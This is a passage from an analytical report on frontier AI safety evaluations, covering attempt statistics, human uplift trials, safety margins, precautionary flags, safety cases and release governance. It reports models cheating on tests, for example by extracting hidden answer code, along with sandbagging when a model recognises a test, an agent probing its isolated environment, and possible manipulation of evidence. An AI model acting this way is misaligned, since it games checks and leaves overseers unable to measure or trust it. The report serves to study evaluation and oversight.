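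Repetition works less well when the attempts share a weakness. A model might succeed 60 percent of the time with one set of tools and never with another. Its average across the two is 30 percent, but evaluators who happen to pick the wrong tools will see it fail ten times out of ten. Spreading the attempts over several set-ups is better than repeating one.

McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five attempts, to exclude lucky results. This rule makes sense for comparing models, but in a safety standard it would more often miss what a model can do. A model with a 30 percent success rate passes that test 47 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if one success is enough. Luck is also unlikely to explain completing 32 steps in order. Reading the transcript of the single success would be a better check than requiring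 a second.

AISI's results show how much uncertainty ten attempts leave. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

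The rate seems to have doubled, but 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 percent. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, their totals would differ by three or more about 37 percent of the time. The second simulation is stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, because that checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had completed it before. AISI also reports three completions of the 32-step attack for GPT-5.5, one more than in the figures Anterola and colleagues used.

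A standard that required a 50 percent success rate would have flagged only the newer checkpoint, while one that required a single success would have flagged both. Flagging both seems right when an attacker can try again. If the attacker could try only once, the success rate would matter more.

AISI has since tested models that anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the latest jump.

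### Trials with human participants

If the feared harm comes from a novice who gets expert advice from a model, evaluators have to test people using the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public laboratory trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet.

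The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no instruction beyond safety and general AI training. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks.

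The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have reduced success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. That range includes a doubling, which Anthropic set as a warning sign in its own trials. The trial therefore doesn't show whether AI helped, and citing it as proof that the models were safe would be a mistake.

The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a standard that relied on this result would miss such an effect about two times in three. By a common approximation, a trial would need around 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise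 from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

AI appeared more helpful on less strict measures. Combining evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Partial progress matters because an attacker might have more than eight weeks.

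The participants probably didn't get the most out of the models either. Forty percent never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect for work done on a screen. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The two studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Together, though, they suggest that manual laboratory work was still a barrier in mid-2025 and that a more skilled user could have got more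 help than either study measured.

Trials like this are too slow to guide each release decision. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the laboratory trial was still running, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the trial's senior authors, also argues that in-depth studies are too slow for commercial release cycles. Such trials may be most useful for checking how well the quick tests predict what people can really do.

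### Scoring models that cheat

METR (2026) ran into a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

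| How METR scores the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Whether the model crosses a threshold set between 12 and 270 hours depends on the scoring rule, and none of the rules is neutral. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. Leaving out attempts with cheating removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

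METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It did not close the loopholes and run the tasks again, which is the obvious remedy. Its judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI supplied the other scores and had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says readers should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

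GPT-5.6 Sol is not unusual in trying to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models did so in AISI's cyber evaluations, from 7.8 percent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Rates like these matter if one success triggers a flag. A model that couldn't do a task but had a 10 percent chance of cheating its way to an apparent success on each attempt would be wrongly flagged in 65 percent of ten-attempt tests.

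Evaluators often use an AI model to grade answers written in ordinary language, which adds another source of error. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an AI grader with three human experts on chemical and biological tests. The grader ranked answers in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them higher, by 18.4 points out of 100 for how usable harmful content was and by 23.8 points for how well models resisted requests for it. With a cut-off based on experts' scores, overrating usability would produce false alarms, and overrating resistance would let unsafe models pass. Jin and colleagues therefore use their grader only to rank models.

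### When a test saturates

A test saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a test can only rule danger out, saturation makes it useless, because frontier models no longer fail it and passing it is only weak evidence of danger. A saturated test with realistic tasks still shows that a model has the ability, but not how far the ability extends beyond those tasks.

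AISI's shorter cyber tasks have reached this stage. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

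AISI keeps the low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, and says that this understates what the models can do. That is a sensible compromise for tracking a trend. But a developer shouldn't use the resulting number to argue that a model is below a threshold, because the limit is meant to make the model fail sometimes.

Evaluators can build harder tests, and AISI is working on ones that use networks with active defenders, but building them gets more difficult every year. Painter said METR spent months designing research tasks that would take a human expert a full working day, then found that the models it tested in 2024 already did about as well as people did in the first two hours. METR also expects many tests based on human performance to stop being useful as models become very good.

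Painter's alternatives are to look at how people use a model, to examine incident reports, or to stop arguing that the model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities and rely on safeguards instead. Evidence from usage and incidents is available only after someone has the model, so it can't show that the first use is safe. When a model has saturated a developer's tests and the developer has no harder ones, the developer no longer has evidence that the model is below the threshold, even if it has no proof that the model is above it.

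### Models that recognise a test

All these methods depend on the model trying to do well. A model might recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperform (sandbagging). It might also behave better than usual, which would distort a test of its conduct but not a test of its ability.

Test environments can reveal a lot to the model being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its isolated systems had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and noted "substantial situational awareness", but did not publish how often this happened.

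A published rate would need careful reading, because a model that mentions being tested in a fifth of its transcripts may have recognised other tests without saying so, and may still have tried its hardest in every test. Cheating rates are only a loose guide. A model that games the scoring has probably worked out that it is being scored, but it is trying to score well rather than hide an ability.

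The effect on detection depends on whether recognition varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose the model that succeeds 30 percent of the time recognises half its attempts as tests and fails those on purpose. Its success rate falls to 15 percent, but ten attempts still have an 80 percent chance of producing at least one success. If it instead recognises half of all test environments and fails every attempt in them on purpose, ten attempts in one environment have only a 49 percent chance of producing a success, and more attempts there could not raise this above 50 percent.

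Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary use and by varying the environments. They can also include models with known hidden abilities and measure how often their methods find those abilities, although the small blind trial by Taylor and colleagues gives little reason to expect a high rate. A standard could at least require developers to report signs of evaluation awareness next to each result, and give less weight to a model's failure at a task where those signs are common.

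METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. OpenAI's monitoring caught the incidents and the company shared them, which suggests that OpenAI might also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This leaves a developer with no test result that is simply good news, because a well-behaved model and a model that hides its behaviour can produce the same transcript. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the two apart, and a traditional test before release does not give them that access.

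## Safety margins, retesting and precautionary flags

Even a perfect test shows only what a model could do when it was tested. The developer's newest models may be much more capable by the time it has built the safeguards that the result requires. A standard therefore needs a safety margin between the test result that triggers action and the capability level believed to be dangerous.

### Calculating the margin

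Let g be the factor by which tests understate ability, and d the number of months in which ability doubles. The developer tests every T months and needs L months to build safeguards. The worst case is a model that scores just below the trigger, because the developer won't look again for T months. If its score is m, events unfold as follows:

1. The model's true ability is already g × m.
2. At the next test, the developer's best model has an ability of g × m × 2^(T/d). The developer flags it and starts building safeguards.
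3. When the safeguards are ready, ability has reached g × m × 2^((T + L)/d).

The safeguards are in time only if this last figure is no higher than the danger level. The trigger must therefore sit below the danger level by a factor of

g × 2^((T + L)/d)

If ability doubles every four months, tests are six months apart, safeguards take three months and tests understate ability by half (g = 2), the factor is about 9.5. If a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the trigger should be a measured 4.2 hours. A model that scores 4.1 hours is not flagged, but it can actually do tasks of 8.2 hours. Six months later its successor can do tasks of 23 hours, and by the time the safeguards are ready it can do tasks of 39 hours.

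Many thresholds have no scale that anyone could divide by 9.5. There is no such thing as a ninth of "significantly help", and a ninth of a percentage score means little. For these, it is easier to express the margin as time:

T + L + d × log₂ g

In the example, this is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 months. The developer can ask forecasters whether a model is likely to reach the threshold within 13 months of its apparent level, and act if they think so.

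The margin has to cover growth during the L months only if the developer keeps improving its models while the safeguards are unfinished. If it stops development as soon as it raises a flag, the factor falls from 9.5 to 5.7. A standard could use both figures, with an early trigger that starts work on the safeguards and a later one that stops development if they aren't ready. False alarms from the early trigger would waste relatively little effort, since the developer would probably need the safeguards soon anyway.

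### How fast ability doubles

The best-known estimates of d come from METR's measurements of time horizon. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. AISI and Anthropic later estimated the doubling time at about four months. The table shows the margin for each estimate, with g kept at 2 and L at three months.

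| Doubling time | Tests every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 16.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 4 months | 9.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 196 days | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

A mistake about the doubling time, d, can use up the whole margin. If a developer sets its trigger for a doubling time of four months but ability doubles every 89 days, a model can reach the danger level more than two months before the safeguards are ready. By the time the safeguards are ready, the model's ability will be 1.8 times that level.

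These estimates are all uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. The pace of improvement may change too. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it used a different index, so the result can't be converted into a doubling time. If d did fall from four months to two, the margin in the example would rise from 9.5 to 45.

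The understatement factor, g, is just as uncertain. When AISI allowed the best models more tokens, its estimate of the length of cyber tasks they could complete rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. Setting g to 7 to match that increase would raise the margin from 9.5 to 33.

Time horizon is also only an indirect measure of danger. It measures software tasks, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. It may be a reasonable guide to hacking ability, but it's a poor guide to whether a model could help a novice handle a virus in a laboratory. Danger may also rise abruptly once a model can do the last difficult step of an attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A margin calculated from smooth growth doesn't protect against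 such a jump. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing rules, such as different retest intervals, than for setting an exact trigger.

### The rules companies have written

Anthropic published the most specific margins and retest rules but has since removed most of them. Its rules use "effective compute", which counts improvements in training efficiency as well as added computing power. A fourfold increase means a model performs as if the developer had trained its predecessor with four times the compute.

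| Anthropic's policy | Margin | When a full retest is due |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 (September 2023) | A sixfold buffer | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of further improvements |
| Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | No fixed size; informal forecasts of later gains | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of further improvements |
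| Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None specified | No fixed trigger; a risk report every three to six months |

The "further improvements" are gains made after the main training, such as fine-tuning (additional training), better prompts and better tools. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it could not measure their effect directly.

A retesting trigger based on effective compute has an advantage over a fixed calendar because it prompts tests sooner when progress speeds up. In an example that Anthropic uses to explain its threshold for AI research, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. At twice the normal rate of progress, effective compute grows 81-fold in a year and a fourfold increase takes about 3.8 months. At that rate, a developer that retested every six months would let effective compute grow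 ninefold between tests.

In the same example, the sixfold buffer would have lasted 9.8 months at the normal rate, assuming that it too referred to effective compute. That is just enough for a six-month interval and three months of work on safeguards, with little left to cover understatement. At twice the normal rate, the buffer would have lasted 4.9 months.

Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because frequent testing left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. This is a fair reason, since a hurried test may understate ability more. But under the formula, if the doubling time is four months, waiting three more months increases the required margin by a factor of 1.7, so better testing would have to reduce g from 2 to about 1.2 to make up for it. If the doubling time is 89 days, better testing would have to eliminate the understatement.

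The company said it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right size. The calculations above support this. But uncertainty about the size is a reason for a generous margin, and a developer that states no figure can decide how much is enough after seeing the results.

Version 2.2 still provided some protection against flagging a model too late. Anthropic left headroom in case someone stole a model, or modified it through the company's own fine-tuning service, and improved it in the months after testing. For automated AI research, it set an early checkpoint that a model would have to reach before the real threshold: the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. Once a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would start testing for the threshold itself and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly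 so. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

Anthropic dropped these rules in its February 2026 rewrite and replaced them with risk reports, which must include evaluation results, and an extra published analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. In version 3.4, a report may describe models as they were up to 30 days before publication. When reports are six months apart, the latest full account can therefore be seven months old. If ability doubled every four months, it would more than triple in that time. The threshold for automated AI research is still forward-looking, because it counts expected acceleration.

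The rewrite also weakened the promise to halt when protections weren't ready. Anthropic now commits to delays only in some competitive situations, such as when it has a significant lead, although it says it may pause in others. A halt and a margin can partly replace each other, because a developer that stops at the flag doesn't need to allow for capability growth while it builds safeguards. A standard with neither a firm halt nor a stated margin gives no assurance that safeguards will be ready in time.

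Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests, with an alert level meant to flag a model before it could reach a dangerous capability between rounds of testing. The formula is based on the same idea, which works only if the company chooses the alert level and the interval together. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI, whose models often change without full retraining, planned in 2025 to use automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, along with occasional in-depth reviews. Automated tests allow a very short interval, but they may have a larger g than a careful study. A developer can use them to decide when the careful study is due, as Anthropic did with its preliminary assessments.

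### The "cannot rule out" rule

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. An ordinary rule requires the developer to flag the model only if the evidence shows that it has. A precautionary rule requires a flag unless the evidence shows that it hasn't, which moves the burden of proof from those who think the model is dangerous to those who want to proceed.

A precautionary rule in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company would then apply the stricter safeguards and check whether the model might also need the next level of safeguards. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the danger either.

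The rule makes the most difference when many results are unclear. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 50 are unsafe, with these results:

| Test result | Unsafe systems | Safe systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the threshold | 25 | 10 |
| Unclear | 23 | 190 |
| Clearly below the threshold | 2 | 750 |

A developer that flags only systems that clearly cross the threshold detects 50 percent of the unsafe systems, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. If it also flags the unclear cases, it detects 96 percent, but the false alarm rate rises to 21 percent and only about one flag in five is correct. For each additional unsafe system it detects, it raises about eight more false alarms (190/23). The precautionary rule is therefore worthwhile if missing an unsafe system is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, a condition that seems easy to meet when the harm is a catastrophe.

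The burden of those false alarms depends on what a flag requires. Under Anthropic's rule, if the full safeguards weren't ready, the company could avoid a halt by using faster measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers, using a weaker model for dangerous subjects or keeping the weights on an isolated network. Such measures shorten L and make a false alarm less burdensome. OpenAI applied the same principle to Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that the model met that level.

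A precautionary rule also gives the developer a reason to test well. Under the ordinary rule, weak tests benefit the developer because they rarely show that a model has crossed a threshold. Under the precautionary rule, the developer must apply the stricter safeguards unless its tests are good enough to show that the model hasn't crossed the threshold.

A developer could also clear the model by accepting weaker evidence. Suppose a model is dangerous if it completes an attack at least 20 percent of the time. To rule this out with 95 percent confidence, the model must fail 14 independent attempts in a row. With 80 percent confidence, eight failures are enough, and with 50 percent confidence, four. The developer could say it had "ruled out" the danger in all three cases, but a model that succeeds exactly 20 percent of the time would pass the strictest version 4 percent of the time and the loosest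 41 percent.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required "strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills and a "compelling case" that the company had not overlooked a major threat, but it did not specify a confidence level. The model also had to be unlikely to reach the threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Each of these phrases leaves room to lower the standard. For example, a developer could treat a foreseeable improvement in tools as surprising, or assume that attackers would not have the best methods. To prevent this, a standard could fix the number of attempts, the confidence level and the assumed attacker's resources before testing begins, and apply any later change only to future models.

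The general rule no longer appears in Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 keeps part of the idea in its threshold for misaligned systems. A system meets that threshold as soon as it is "plausible" that it could carry out sabotage that greatly raises the chance of a later catastrophe, so Anthropic doesn't have to prove that it could. The two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are worded as abilities and include no instruction for unclear cases. This omission matters more for the higher threshold, where tests are less developed and unclear results are likely. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections for the lower one anyway.

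Once nearly every frontier model is too capable to be cleared under a precautionary rule, the rule gives the developer little information about which models are more dangerous. It would still have served its purpose if the stricter safeguards were ready by then.

### Testing before release can be too late

A test just before release can keep a dangerous model from the public, but some of the danger exists earlier. A thief can steal the weights while the model is in training. An agent can attack outside systems from a training or test environment, as in the Hugging Face breach. Once staff use the model for their own work, it could sabotage research or speed up the development of a more dangerous successor. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that some kinds of misalignment were more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use within the company than through outside use.

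Developers need to test models during training, before internal use and before release. Anthropic's rule called for testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute, so a training run that ended with 20 times the compute of the last fully tested model would have passed two test points, at 4 and 16 times. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy also said that once a model required stronger security, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. It would enforce this by monitoring new models during pretraining.

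Tests during training are more likely to understate ability, because a partly trained model may not yet follow instructions or use tools well. Evaluators can give a copy of the model some quick extra training before testing it, but the result still needs a wider safety margin than a test of the finished model. Log-perplexity is a useful supplementary measure at this stage.

Companies need to decide separately whether a model is safe for internal use. OpenAI says it emphasises isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse on release. Anthropic has a review before internal deployment, but version 3.4 of its policy allows it 30 days to publish after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Outsiders may therefore learn of the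 risk only after staff have been using the model for weeks. The company has to rely on the earlier review to prevent harm, though publication can later help outsiders hold it accountable for its decision.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards at all stages of training, citing the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many of Astra's training and testing jobs had to wait while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, and that the move caused significant costs and delays. This is an example of L when a developer has not built the safeguards in advance. OpenAI had to stop some of its work because it no longer had a margin in which to finish the safeguards.

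OpenAI also introduced a precautionary rule for individual alerts. Automated monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft while models train or use tools. If an alert suggests that a model has violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing one job disrupts far less work than delaying a release, so OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. The rule can limit damage from an attack in progress, but it cannot replace testing beforehand, because a capable agent may do serious harm in less than half an hour.

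Testing also has to continue after release, because users find better prompts and tools. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again and add safeguards or withdraw it. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the safety margin for a downloadable model has to cover every improvement users might make while the model remains in use.

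## Judging the safeguards of a flagged system, and who decides

Once a developer has flagged a system, somebody has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for training or release to continue. The main tool for this is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

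### Claim, argument and evidence

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends a safety case for models that can help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The developer should start by claiming that neither use of its products nor theft of the model's weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It can support this claim by dividing it into checkable statements and gathering evidence for each.

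| Argument | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't reliably get past the safety filters | Attacks by red teams, and by outsiders paid for each jailbreak they report | Someone finds a method that the testers didn't try |
| The company quickly detects and stops misuse | Trials with planted misuse | An attacker spreads the questions over many accounts |
| Opportunistic thieves can't take the weights | Simulated break-ins | A thief gets in through a supplier's software |

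Filters and misuse detection protect against the same route to harm, so one can partly make up for the other. Theft is a separate route, and the claim is true only if both routes are blocked. If the developer is 95 percent sure that it has blocked the first route, 95 percent sure that it has blocked the second, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 90 percent sure of the claim (0.95 × 0.95).

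This is a control argument, which relies on safeguards to prevent harm from a model assumed to have the dangerous ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists two other common kinds: inability arguments, which can rarely be made for a flagged system, and alignment arguments, meaning that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Evidence for an alignment argument is harder to trust. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may have manipulated key evidence.

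A safety case can also fail because of what it leaves out. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If they draw it too narrowly, some risks go unaddressed. For example, a case that covered a public chatbot but not the version that staff use would miss sabotage inside the company. Engineers also usually assess a system in a specified environment and for its intended use. This is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which people use in settings nobody specified. It is also a poor fit for a claim about weapons, which is entirely about deliberate misuse.

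Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, and would probably give in to the pressure to keep going. This objection seems most convincing for arguments about what a model intends. Developers can at least attack a filter or an isolated network and count the failures, although the count is weaker evidence than it may seem.

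### What a clean test record proves

If a filter blocks all 300 independent attacks in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 percent (3/300) on its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. But an attacker who made 100 independent attempts against a filter with a 1 percent failure rate would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

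Even then, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If one of 1,000 kinds of jailbreak works every time and the others never work, testers who try 300 at random have a 70 percent chance of missing the one that works. If they miss it, they would correctly conclude that fewer than 1 percent of the attacks succeed, since the true share is 0.1 percent. But once somebody finds that jailbreak and posts it online, every attacker can use it. Anthropic says it expects to meet its criteria for these weapons continuously but cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

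Testers can get a more useful figure by measuring effort. If a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds nothing, then by the same rule, equally skilled people would probably find a jailbreak at most once every 1,000 hours on average. The developer can compare this rate with the effort it expects from attackers. If 10,000 equally skilled attackers each spent an hour, they could still find up to ten jailbreaks on average.

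Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Comparing the two groups' findings would also give a rough estimate of how many jailbreaks both had missed. Suppose staff find 20 jailbreaks, outsiders find 15, and 12 are on both lists. Staff found 80 percent of the outsiders' jailbreaks (12/15). If they also found 80 percent of all jailbreaks, there are 25 in total, and the two groups together have found 23. The true total is probably higher, because both groups are likely to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones.

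### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

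The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines, under which developers should penalise models that exploit faults in their training tasks. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set a rate at which further progress is blocked. Storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them makes incidents easier to investigate. A live monitor with a high detection rate should be able to pause a run automatically.

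The guidelines also cover how staff make decisions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz lists dissents in the form of pre-mortems (accounts of how a run might go wrong), an assessment of the remaining risk, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He considers the full list a large improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would provide much more evidence. If safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, a company that counts only the successful ones leaves out 90% of attempts.

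The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI described a wider process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment.

OpenAI trusts a model's alignment least during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. During internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the internet, the company's messages and its code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The safety review therefore has to put more weight on the model's alignment, and OpenAI monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. IT之家 also reports that a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.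 The harm an agent can do also depends on how quickly someone notices a problem and gives that order.

A staged process can catch failures while few people have access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access. The company found the failures before a wider release, but only after it had given staff a model whose failures its tests could not detect.

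OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. As with multiple tests, adding layers helps much less if they share a weakness. A safety case therefore needs evidence of how well the layers work together, as well as test results for each one.

### From the test team to the board

At a company like OpenAI, the evidence goes from a test team to a safety group, then to senior management and the board. Commercial pressure can lead any of them to change a flag to a pass.

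The test team decides how hard to attack the safeguards and how to summarise the results, and a fixed launch date limits both. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026. He describes a culture of "perpetual sprints", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

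An accurate summary can still make a flagged system appear to have passed. Suppose the standard tolerates a failure rate of 2 percent, and testers get past a filter in 2 of 200 attempts. The observed rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 3.6 percent. A manager who hears only "1 percent, within tolerance" won't know that the filter may not meet the standard. If engineers then block those two attacks and repeat the same 200, they will see no failures, but the result will provide almost no evidence about other attacks.

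Staff also need to feel able to raise concerns. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers shortly before Robinson's resignation became public. It said they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that this could discourage others from speaking openly. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, colleagues may become more cautious about what they tell people outside the company.

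OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, as the company's 2025 framework requires. The framework sets no numerical threshold, so the group can accept a weaker safeguard when a stronger one would delay a launch. The independence of the staff who supply the evidence matters too. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the company merged its safety and research teams under one executive, who may have to choose between a research deadline and an objection from the safety staff.

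The Decoder reported in 2025 that the group only makes recommendations and management makes the final decision. A chief executive has to consider revenue, investors and competitors as well as safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Even if this promise is sincere, the company still judges whether AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover that he was wrong.

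A board could overrule management, but it depends on management for most of its information. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. This wording doesn't commit either body to examining every case. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the arrangements at three companies. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Google DeepMind lists three councils that might approve a response, joined by "and/or", so outsiders can't tell whose approval it needs.

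Giving several people a veto would make it harder for one manager to pass an unsafe system. If three people each had an independent 50 percent chance of recognising a bad safety case, at least one would object 88 percent of the time. Mowshowitz favours many veto points and would give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well as the three leaders in OpenAI's guidelines. The benefit would be smaller if the people with vetoes all relied on the same summary or reported to the same boss.

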